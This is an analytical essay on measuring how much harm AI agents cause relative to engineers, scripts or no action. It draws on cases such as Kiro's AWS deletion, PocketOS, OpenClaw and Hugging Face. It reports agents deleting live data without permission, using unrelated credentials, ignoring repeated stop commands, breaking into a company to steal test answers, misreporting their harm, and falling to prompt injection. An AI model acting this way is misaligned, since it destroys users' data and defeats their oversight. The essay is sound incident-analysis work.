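# Comparing the harm done by AI agents with that of human operators and conventional software

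## What comparing an agent's harm with a baseline means

Comparing the harm done by AI agents with that of human operators and conventional software is a way to work out how much of the harm in an accident comes from using an agent. An *LLM agent* is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, decides which tools to use and acts on the results. Companies let such agents change code, run cloud servers, send email and move money. People and ordinary programs also make mistakes when they do this work. So when an agent deletes a database, working out how much the agent added to the loss requires both the actual loss and a baseline, which is the loss to expect if a person or an ordinary program had done the job, or if nobody had done it.

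### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025 some customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost the use of AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending on Amazon's cloud services. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, relying on four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They said that the interruption lasted 13 hours and happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and data on which a service runs. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same *permissions*, or rights to read, change and delete things, as the engineer using them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

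Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role (a named bundle of permissions), a mistake that "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Amazon also said the interruption had affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

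The two sides disagree about fewer facts than their tone suggests. Both accept that Cost Explorer was interrupted in December, that an AI tool was in use at the time, and that permissions were too broad. Amazon called the event brief without giving a duration. Beth Pariseau pointed out in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that the company neither confirmed nor denied the central claim, that Kiro had deleted a live environment. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never published it. The engineer's request to Kiro is not public either. If a post on longform.social is accurate, AWS declined to clarify the request, but a spokesperson said the engineer had thought their own privileges were narrower than they were.

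The dispute over the alleged second outage is more straightforwardly factual. Several employees told the Financial Times about an earlier disruption. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports that three of them linked it to Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers. Amazon first said that "in both instances, this was user error, not AI error", as quoted in Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report*. Its public statement then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. These answers are compatible if there was a second event and the newspaper placed it in the wrong division, though that would still leave open how, if at all, an AI tool was involved.

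The remaining dispute is about a comparison, which more facts about that day in December would not settle. Amazon's sentence about "any developer tool" or "manual action" contains two baselines, another program running under the same misconfigured role and an engineer typing commands under it. The comparison could easily come out differently for each. A script would delete the environment only if somebody had written the deletion into it, whereas an engineer would have to decide at the time that deleting a live service was a sensible way to repair it.

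"Could occur" is also a weak claim, though surely a true one, since ordinary software can fail on this scale. Amazon blamed a bug in conventional automation software for a much larger AWS outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours. In July 2026 Cost Explorer itself went wrong again. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* (2026) reported that a unit pricing error had produced estimated bills in the billions and even trillions of dollars, and nobody blamed an agent. But neither failure is evidence of how often an ordinary tool, or a person, would have deleted the environment when given Kiro's task and permissions. Amazon addressed frequency when it told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though without published counts it is hard to know whether anyone had looked.

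The case against Amazon has the same gap, because Kiro's choice to delete does not show that the engineer would have chosen something else. The Decoder argued that the new safeguards, which include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, are hard to reconcile with the explanation of user error. This argument seems weak to me, because peer review catches engineers' mistakes as well as agents', so a company would add it under either explanation.

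### The terms of the comparison

An *agent incident* is an event in which an action that an LLM agent chose caused harm. The definition follows Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), who collected reports of such events and rebuilt many of them as experiments in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They require that the agent itself acted, through a tool. The Kiro case qualifies if the Financial Times report is accurate. After a run of outages on its shopping site, Amazon said in March 2026 that one of them involved an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Although AI contributed to that outage, it does not qualify as an agent incident because a person took the action.

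A *hazard* is the feature of the environment that makes an ordinary action harmful. Wang and colleagues use the example of Replit, a company whose coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. In their reconstruction, the hazard is a test suite that shares its database with the live site, so running the tests, which programmers do all day, wipes the customer's records. In the Kiro case, the likely hazard is the misconfigured role. Deleting and recreating a test environment is routine, but the same command causes an outage when the role allows it to run on the live environment.

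The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events divided by the number of tasks or sessions in which they could have occurred. Most public discussion of agents leaves out this denominator. Wang and colleagues found 63 incidents that met their criteria in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. The number could have risen because agents became more dangerous, because people gave them far more work, or because journalists became more interested. In an experiment, researchers know the denominator. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions that contained a hazard, a rate of 18%. That rate does not apply to everyday work, because most everyday tasks contain no hazard.

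The *baseline* is the alternative with which the agent's harm is compared. Three recur:

- The *human baseline* is the harm to expect if a specified kind of person had done the same task with the same access. "Specified" matters, because a trainee and a senior engineer are different baselines.
- The *software baseline* is the harm to expect if a conventional program with fixed rules had done the task.
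- The *no-action baseline* is what would have happened if nobody and nothing had done it.

*Excess harm* is then a subtraction:

excess harm = the agent's expected harm − the baseline's expected harm

"Expected" harm is the average over many tasks of the same kind, calculated by multiplying how often harm occurs by how large it is when it does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent does 1,000 maintenance tasks and deletes a live environment in 4 of them, interrupting service for 13 hours each time. Its expected harm is 52 hours per 1,000 tasks. If engineers with the same role would have deleted the environment once, causing 13 hours of interruption, the agent's excess harm is 39 hours. If they would have done it four times, the excess is zero. If they would have done it six times, the excess is minus 26 hours, and the agent was the safer choice. Amazon's "could occur" is true in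 all three cases, so it doesn't establish whether the agent did more harm than engineers would have.

The excess changes just as much when the agent's record stays the same and only the baseline changes. Compared with a script that contains no delete command, the excess is the full 52 hours. Compared with taking no action, it may be smaller, because unrepaired faults also cause interruptions. If those interruptions would have totaled 20 hours, the excess is 32 hours.

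### What might be particular to an agent

A positive excess shows that the agent did more harm than the baseline, but does not show why. An *agent-specific property* is a feature of the agent that the chosen baseline lacks and that contributed to the harm. The features below are only candidates, because whether each one counts depends on the baseline and on whether it contributed to the harm.

The most obvious candidate in the Kiro case is that an agent chooses its own means to a goal. A conventional program carries out the steps its author wrote, whereas an agent receives an aim, such as fixing a fault, and picks the steps itself, including some its user would have forbidden if asked. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Engineers also choose their own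 means, so the relevant difference from a human baseline is which means an agent tends to choose. The Kiro case provides little evidence about this difference. GPT-5.6-luna did no harm in 30 sessions of a rebuilt version of the incident.

Agents may also treat text that they read as instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an order in a web page or an email, and an agent that opens it while working may carry the order out. Wang and colleagues judged 199 incidents eligible for replication, and 82 of these were prompt injections, mostly demonstrations by researchers. Only 2 of the 72 incidents that did harm in the wild were prompt injections. Models differ a great deal in this respect too. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 test sessions with planted or otherwise untrusted instructions.

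Agents also work faster than human operators, though scripts are usually faster still. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that diagnosed a fault in the middle of the night in 13 minutes and 35 seconds, before the engineer on call had typed anything. Of that agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. An agent that deleted data at the same pace would leave a supervisor little time to step in.

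One model can also run as many copies with the same dispositions. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes how Amazon had thousands of agents write the code for a single product. Engineers differ in their training and habits of caution, so one will often notice that another's idea is bad. Copies of a model offer less of that protection. Wang and colleagues took 208 sessions that had ended in harm, went back to the first harmful step and let the same model choose again five times. Only 14 of the sessions were rare slips, in which the model caused harm in fewer than three of the five repeats. A mistake that one copy makes is therefore likely to recur when another copy meets the same situation.

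Agents can lose earlier instructions. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long session exceeds the limit, the agent's software may replace the older part with a summary. One user of OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. The agent lost that instruction when it condensed its history, and it deleted more than 200 emails. According to AWS research described in Fortune (2026), agents that reason for a long time without checking the system also form assumptions about its state that drift away from the facts. People forget instructions and work from outdated assumptions too, so comparing agents with human operators would require measuring how much they differ in this respect.

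Finally, an agent has no personal stake. An engineer who deletes a live service may lose a bonus, a reputation or a job, and that risk presumably makes engineers hesitate. This is the most speculative candidate, because nothing like it is among the eleven root causes that Wang and colleagues used to label their incidents, and it is hard to see how an experimenter would give an agent something to lose.

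Features of the deployment, such as broad permissions, missing backups, or the lack of a confirmation step before a deletion, are a separate matter. The people who set up the system choose these, and a rough test is whether the feature would still be there if a person were doing the agent's work. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code when the agent erased the live site and its database. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation had misidentified what was safe to delete. The mistake passes the test, since it would also have been there if Grigorev had done the work without an agent. But Grigorev also wrote that letting the agent make and execute the changes from end to end had removed safety checks. Those checks consisted partly of Grigorev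 looking at each step, and they disappeared because an agent was doing the work.

Wang and colleagues label 21 of the 72 real-world incidents "unchecked authority", meaning that the agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require. If the baseline is a person with the same access and the same lack of checks, the effect of the missing check cancels out. If the baseline is a person working under the company's usual rules, the missing check increases the agent's excess harm. The first comparison isolates the agent's effect, while the second is closer to what a company needs to know when it decides whether to hand over the work without those checks.

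On the Financial Times account, the December interruption happened because Kiro had a role that gave it access to the live environment and chose to delete that environment. Amazon blamed only the access, calling the interruption "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". A narrower role would have prevented it whether a person or an agent was using that role, and so would a different choice of repair. How much of the harm to attribute to Kiro depends on how often an engineer with the same role and task would also have deleted the environment.

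## Establishing what the agent did

Comparing Kiro with an engineer assumes that Kiro deleted the environment, which Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied. If Kiro did not delete it, the calculated difference in harm would measure something else, such as an engineer's slip or a backup that had stopped running. The facts therefore have to be established before the comparison, which is often hard because the people who know them are usually also the ones who could be blamed.

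### A lost television season

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased a finished season of The Challenge Sverige, a reality competition, about five weeks before its scheduled premiere on 22 November. The newspaper's anonymous sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* says that Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edited episodes were gone and moved the premiere to 2027.

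TV4 then changed its explanation more than once, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. At first TV4 said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later said that this was not a case of an "independently acting" agent and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Finally TV4 announced that its own investigation had traced the loss to a "human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment and referred questions to TV4, whose own news desk had at first repeated the newspaper's version, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*.

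Neither account included a server log, and at least three versions of events are still possible. An employee may have deleted the files by hand, in which case there was no agent incident to compare. An employee may have told an agent to clear the wrong folder. A colleague given the same instruction might well have cleared it too, so the agent's excess harm could be close to zero. Or the agent may have chosen to delete the files while doing another job, as Aftonbladet's sources imply, in which case what a person would have done matters a great deal.

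Lindqvist's phrase about an independently acting agent rules out only the last version. "Not AI" seems to rule out the second as well, but Amazon also said "not AI error" about events in which an AI tool was in use. Digital Trends concluded that Lindqvist had not ruled out AI entirely. All the versions agree that the backup failed, so the season would have been lost whoever or whatever deleted it. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again.

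### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and its cloud provider published accounts. PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental firms and kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. The day after the deletion, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Railway and Cursor, the maker of the coding agent, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, accepting some of the criticism and disputing the rest.

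The database was stored on a *volume*, which is a virtual disk. A *token* is a string of characters that works like a password for programs. A program that has one can send commands to Railway through its API, the interface Railway provides for software.

| What happened | Agent's choice or environment |
|---|---|
| The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in *staging*, a copy of the system for testing. | Environment |
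| It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning login details that did not fit. | Environment |
| It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked for. | Agent's choice |
| It looked for a token and took one from a file that had nothing to do with the task. | Agent's choice |
| Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. | Environment |
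| The agent sent Railway a single command to delete a volume. | Agent's choice |
| The volume held the live data, and Railway's API deleted it at once, without asking for confirmation. | Environment |
| The backups went with the volume, or appeared to. | Environment |
| Railway recovered the data about two days later. | Environment |

The agent could have prevented the loss by stopping to ask about the mismatch, and Railway could have prevented it by requiring a confirmation that the agent could not complete by itself, so the rows do not translate into shares of blame. Crane and Abdelwahab print the same delete command, so that step is well supported. What the agent did beforehand is known mainly from Crane's account. Crane's post includes the command and the agent's later explanation but no session log.

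The two accounts differ on whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything, and that users had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced the broadest token. A token limited to staging should have kept the agent away from the live data. However, none of the limits Abdelwahab lists restricts which operations a token can perform, so a token for managing the live project's domains could presumably still have deleted that project's volumes. On either account, the token's breadth was a feature of the environment rather than the agent, because a person who picked it up would have had the same power.

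Early reports said the data was lost, and Crane had good reason to think so. The FAQ in Railway's *Volume Backups* said the feature would not help customers who deleted the volume. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, rental firms had no record of customers who came to collect cars, so Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

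Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed that the data was recovered, and that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the backups "look unavailable" and that Railway also keeps copies at another site, but did not say which copy the company had used.

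The harm was therefore about two days of disruption and a good deal of manual work, and not the permanent loss of three months of records. Anyone who took the size of the harm from Crane's first post would overstate what the agent cost. The mistake is easy to make. One report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, still has the newest recoverable copy as three months old, although the catalogue's own summary mentions the recovery. (Wang and colleagues kept a count of corrected reports among the incidents they collected.)

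Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost live data through the same command. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes finding two volumes in conflict, trying to fix the problem by deleting one, and picking the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion only if they made it in the dashboard, the website where they manage their account by hand. The post doesn't mention an agent. If a person sent the command, this is one example of how people act when faced with the same hazard, but one example isn't enough to estimate a rate.

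It also makes the recovery at PocketOS harder to interpret. Railway told another customer that its data was gone for good, but restored PocketOS's data within days, after a post that drew millions of views. Railway may have had usable copies only of PocketOS's data, or it may have looked harder for them. Either way, much of the difference in harm arose after the deletion.

Railway has since applied the 48-hour period to deletions through the API as well, which protects both people and agents. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) justifies the change by saying that a human hesitates before a bad command, while an agent calls the next tool. Railway published no figures to support this claim about the human baseline.

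### Why the agent's confession proves little

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not checked this or read Railway's documentation, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Crane presented this reply as the agent's testimony, and Live Science took its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, from it.

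A language model produces an answer like this as it produces all its text, by generating words that fit the conversation so far. Here the conversation included the deletion of a database and a user's request for an explanation. An apology that lists the broken rules fits that conversation whether the agent had misread the environment, lost track of an instruction or followed a habit from its training. The model may still have access to its earlier working notes, but an investigator can read those directly.

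Even notes written before an action are imperfect evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cautions that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. An explanation the model writes afterwards, on request, is even weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues also recorded agents that misreported the harm they had done.

The text of the confession gives reasons to doubt it. The agent accused itself of breaking a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code. But it deleted the volume through Railway's API, not with a git command, so at most it broke the spirit of that rule. The confession as Crane published it also doesn't mention the token, which the agent needed to delete anything.

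Some of the agent's account could be checked. A session log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation or looked up which environment used the volume. If notes it wrote before running the command described the volume as belonging to staging, the "guess" would have some support. But to find out whether that belief caused the deletion, someone would have to give the agent the correct information and see whether it deleted the volume anyway.

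The deletion is equally weak evidence of what the agent was aiming at. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone cannot establish that a model is misaligned, that is, that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The essay adds that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

### The records an investigator needs

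Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three kinds and match each to the records that could confirm it. They take the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from one person's error to the organisation's practices.

*System factors* are the developers' choices of training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and *scaffolding* (the code that connects the model to its tools). One possible system factor in the PocketOS case is Cursor's protection against destructive commands. Crane says the company advertised this protection, but it did not stop the deletion. To find out why, an investigator would need the system prompt, the scaffolding's logs and the developer's record of recent changes.

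The token is a *contextual factor*, a condition of the particular job. Contextual factors cover how the user defined the task, which tools the agent could use and what information it came across, including any text an attacker planted. To examine them, the investigator needs the user's prompts, everything the agent read from outside sources, and details of each tool, such as its permissions and its state before and after the agent used it.

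*Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use the term for flaws that show in the agent's behaviour, without assuming that it has a human-like mind. If the agent at PocketOS overlooked a sign that the volume served live customers, it made an error of observation. If it saw the sign but missed its importance, it made an error of understanding. If it understood the sign and still deleted the volume without asking Crane, it made an error of decision. Because all three errors lead to the same command, telling them apart requires the model's written reasoning, though imperfect, and a timed record of what the agent did.

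The framework was built to diagnose incidents, and it does not separate causes specific to agents from those that also affect people, who overlook warnings and misjudge consequences too. It helps with a comparison by identifying the conditions the baseline has to share. Leaving the over-broad token out of a human baseline for PocketOS would attribute Railway's and Crane's part in the loss to the agent.

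Outsiders rarely get these records. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Public notices describe what the attack did, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. A fix for one of these problems might not fix the other.

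Records also expire. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage altogether. An inquiry that starts two months after an incident may find that the developer no longer has the records.

Even a complete log covers only one run, so it cannot show whether the agent would do the same thing again or which feature of the situation led it to act as it did. A proposal of 28 July 2026, listed among METR's *Updates*, therefore set out the access that outside investigators might need. METR wrote it in response to OpenAI's admission that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a test. The agents took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, and OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic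 behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also asks for full transcripts or the original environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar episodes. For the most thorough inquiries, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

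OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face incident, but METR could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was presumably a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out the most direct test of why the model had acted as it did.

### What incident catalogues leave out

Counting many incidents does not resolve the difficulties of single cases. The AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, with a date, a short summary, the parties involved and three press reports. Ezell and colleagues point out that such databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions and lack the logs and system details that would reveal causes. They are useful for learning what sorts of harm occur, but they cannot supply a harm rate, because nobody files a report when an agent finishes a task without causing harm.

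The number of incidents in a catalogue is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = tasks × harm rate × share of harmful events that somebody reports

A comparison needs each group's harm rate, but a catalogue of incidents gives only a count, which is the product of the harm rate, the number of tasks and the share of incidents the press covered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catalogue lists 40 deletions of live data by agents and 2 by engineers. Both groups could have the same harm rate despite this twentyfold difference. If each group did a million tasks and deleted live data 100 times, and the press covered 40% of the agents' deletions and 2% of the engineers', the catalogue would show these figures. It would also show them if the press covered both groups equally and agents did twenty times as much work at the same harm rate.

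Unequal coverage is a realistic worry. According to Leib, Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, whereas antjanlaban's got one reply from Railway's staff and an automatic message that closed the thread. Many deletions by people probably never become known outside the company where they happened.

Companies that run agents can count the tasks that end without incident, and occasionally one publishes the total. TechFeed reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found that in six of them, or one in 23,501, Claude models had reached the live systems of a total of three real organisations. The models had been told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

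Even this denominator may be too large, because it may include runs in properly sealed environments, where the model could not reach a real company. If the connection was open in one run out of ten, the rate among those runs was ten times as high, about one in 2,350. The figure also does not measure how often human testers would have attacked a real company if given the same false assurance and open connection.

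## Choosing between a human, a program and no action

After an agent incident, people ask whether the agent caused the event, whether using an agent raised the expected harm, and who should be held responsible for the loss. A baseline of how often people do the same harm settles only the question about expected harm. Companies and their critics tend to use it for all three, often by claiming that someone else would have caused the harm anyway.

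### An engineer about to run the same command

Suppose an agent is deleting unused volumes from a company's cloud account, and at 10:00 it deletes a volume that holds live customer data. An engineer working through the same list has already typed the same command and would have pressed Enter at 10:05.

The agent caused this deletion, because its command ran and the engineer's did not. But under the *but-for test*, the usual legal test of causation, an action causes a loss only if the loss would not have happened without it. The data would have been gone by 10:05 even without the agent's command, and the engineer's command made no difference, so by this test nobody caused the loss. Philosophers call such cases *preemption*, and they are a standard reason not to define causation as a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

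Definitions of harm divide in the same way. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) distinguishes accounts based on what an action caused from comparative accounts, which are based on how much worse off it left someone than they would otherwise have been. On a comparative account, the agent's harm is limited to the five minutes before the engineer would have deleted the data anyway. The paper's model scores each outcome from 0 to 1 and adds a default score. If the default is the score for a customer who still has their data, the deletion leaves the customer below it, regardless of what the engineer was about to do.

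Expected harm depends on rates, and one engineer who was about to run the same command is little evidence of a rate. In the invented figures used earlier, an agent deletes a live environment in 4 of 1,000 maintenance tasks, engineers would have done so in 1, and each deletion causes 13 hours of interruption. The agent's excess harm is 39 hours, whether or not the engineers' deletion would have happened on one of the agent's four bad tasks. If it would have, "an engineer would have done it anyway" is true of one incident and false of three; if not, it is false of all four. The engineer in the example is also a biased observation, since nobody would have looked at that half-typed command if the agent had not just had an accident.

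Even for this one event, a human's deletion counts as "the same deletion" only if it would have had the same consequences. An engineer who would have copied the volume first would not have caused the same loss.

The company should answer for the deletion whether the agent or the engineer did it, because it gave both the power to delete customers' data, and the customers have the same complaint at 10:00 as they would have had at 10:05. A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly about a chatbot. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees, and wrote that it made no difference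 whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page, which is conventional software. The chatbot only gave information, so this was not an agent incident, but the same reasoning would apply to a deleted volume.

The engineer's half-typed command may still matter when assigning responsibility. If a careful engineer following the company's instructions would have deleted the volume, the instructions were probably at fault, and whoever wrote them bears some responsibility. But the half-typed command is evidence about only one engineer, who may have been careless.

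### Matching the baseline to the decision

Expected harm depends on the baseline, and mathematics does not help in choosing one. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) treats the baseline, which it calls the default action, as an input that must be specified for any question about harm, along with a causal model of the decision and a measure of how good each outcome is. The paper compares this to a medical trial, where a treatment's effect has no meaning until someone specifies the treatment it is compared with. It offers no general method for choosing the default.

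The baseline for judging an agent usually comes from the decision at hand. Suppose a company pays for cloud disks that nobody uses and wants to delete them. The invented figures below give the expected cost over a year, excluding wages and software fees.

| Who deletes the disks | Live data deleted by mistake | Storage fees for unused disks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
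| Engineers | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| A script | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Nobody | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The script deletes only disks that match a strict rule, so it makes few mistakes but leaves some unused disks behind.

A company that is considering taking this job away from its engineers needs the human baseline, and on these figures the agent saves it $10,000 a year. If it has already decided to automate the job and is choosing how, it needs the software baseline, and the agent costs $5,000 more than the script. If it is deciding whether to clear out the disks at all, it should compare the agent with taking no action, and the agent saves $40,000. These results do not conflict, because each uses a different baseline. An executive who reports only the first to a board that is choosing between an agent and a script has left out the comparison the board needs.

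The baseline should be the alternative that would really have been used, because the comparison is meant to measure the difference the decision made. Otherwise, a vendor can make its agent look safer by comparing it with a hurried trainee, and a critic can make the same agent look worse by comparing it with a senior engineer whose every command a colleague reviews, though the company may not have intended to employ either. The realistic alternative can be modest. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without authorization. The reporter, Geoffrey Fowler, would presumably have done the shopping himself, so the human baseline is Fowler, not a professional buyer.

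Companies often have evidence of what they would have done. They can look at who did the job the year before, what the budget provided for, and what happens to the work on days when the agent is down. Where the answer is a mixture, the baseline can be one too:

baseline's expected harm = (share done by people × harm if people do it) + (share done by a program × harm if a program does it) + (share left undone × harm if nobody does it)

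If engineers would have handled half of the disks and nobody would have touched the rest, the baseline is half of $30,000 plus half of $60,000, or $45,000, and the agent saves $25,000. This assumes that the two halves are alike. Engineers would probably have started with the most expensive disks, in which case leaving the others alone would have cost less than the formula gives.

A serious objection is that this rule excuses agents wherever existing practice is bad. Suppose a company's engineers share one password that gives full access, and they delete live environments in 6 of every 1,000 tasks. An agent that deletes them in 4 of every 1,000 has a negative excess, although engineers at a well-run company would do so in only 1.

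The negative excess correctly supports replacing those engineers, because fewer customers lose their data after the switch. It does not show that four deletions are acceptable. That depends on what the company owes its customers, which is part of the question of who should answer for the harm, and the company's own bad habits are a poor defence there. An American appeals court ruled on a similar point in the *T.J. Hooper* (1932). It held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply them either.

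The objection is stronger against a company that could have improved its practice at the same time. If a few days' work would have narrowed permissions for both agents and engineers, then using engineers with narrower permissions was also a real option, and the company should compare the agent with that as well. Against engineers who delete one environment per 1,000 tasks, the agent's excess is three deletions. Publishing both results, minus two and plus three, makes it hard for the company to use its old practice to excuse the agent's harm.

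The real alternative to an agent also changes over time. Once a company has dismissed the engineers who used to do a job, its alternative a year later may be leaving the job undone, and almost any agent will look indispensable by comparison. Anyone judging the original decision should compare the agent with the alternative the company had at the time.

### When nobody would have done the task

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and lost more than 200 emails. The story spread partly because her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She had told the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (her posts, quoted in Willison, 2026). The same routine had worked for weeks on a "toy inbox" she used for testing. Her real inbox was so large that it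 triggered *compaction*, the condensing of the agent's history, and the instruction to wait disappeared.

The agent then began deleting mail. Willison describes screenshots that include a command with a comment that it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing and told it three times to stop, each time in different words. It carried on until she ran to the computer and shut down its processes. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the inbox held personal email, and other users later told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces a reply in which Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake".

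Compaction explains why the agent started without permission, but not why it continued after Yue's later messages. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) combines the two, describing an agent that ignored its user's commands. Yue didn't have a full explanation herself. She had deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's settings, but thought she might have missed one.

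None of these accounts mentions a human assistant who would otherwise have sorted the mail. The inbox was private, and Yue wanted suggestions that she could act on herself. Without the agent, the old messages would most likely have stayed where they were, at least until she found the time to sort them. The agent should therefore be compared with the no-action baseline, and its excess harm seems to be the whole loss of several hundred emails.

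Any worker would do badly on this comparison, because it counts only the harm that comes from doing a task, and doing nothing causes none of that harm. A human secretary who deleted one letter by mistake in ten years would have a positive excess, since an untouched inbox loses no messages to careless sorting. So would surgeons if we counted deaths on the operating table, since there are none when nobody operates.

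The remedy is to count the task's benefit, either by subtracting it from the worker's harm or by adding the harm of leaving the task undone to the no-action baseline, as the table of cloud disks does with storage fees. Doing both counts the same benefit twice. If the company subtracted $60,000 of saved fees from the agent's harm and also added $60,000 to the harm of inaction, the agent would appear to save $100,000 when it actually saves $40,000.

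Suppose B is the benefit of a successful inbox clean-up, L is the loss from a disastrous one, and p is the chance of disaster. The clean-up is worth attempting if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L, so p must be less than B ÷ (B + L). If a tidy inbox would save its owner 2 hours of searching over the next year, and it would take 40 hours to ask people to resend several hundred lost emails, the clean-up is worth attempting only if the chance of disaster is below 2 ÷ 42, or about 5%.

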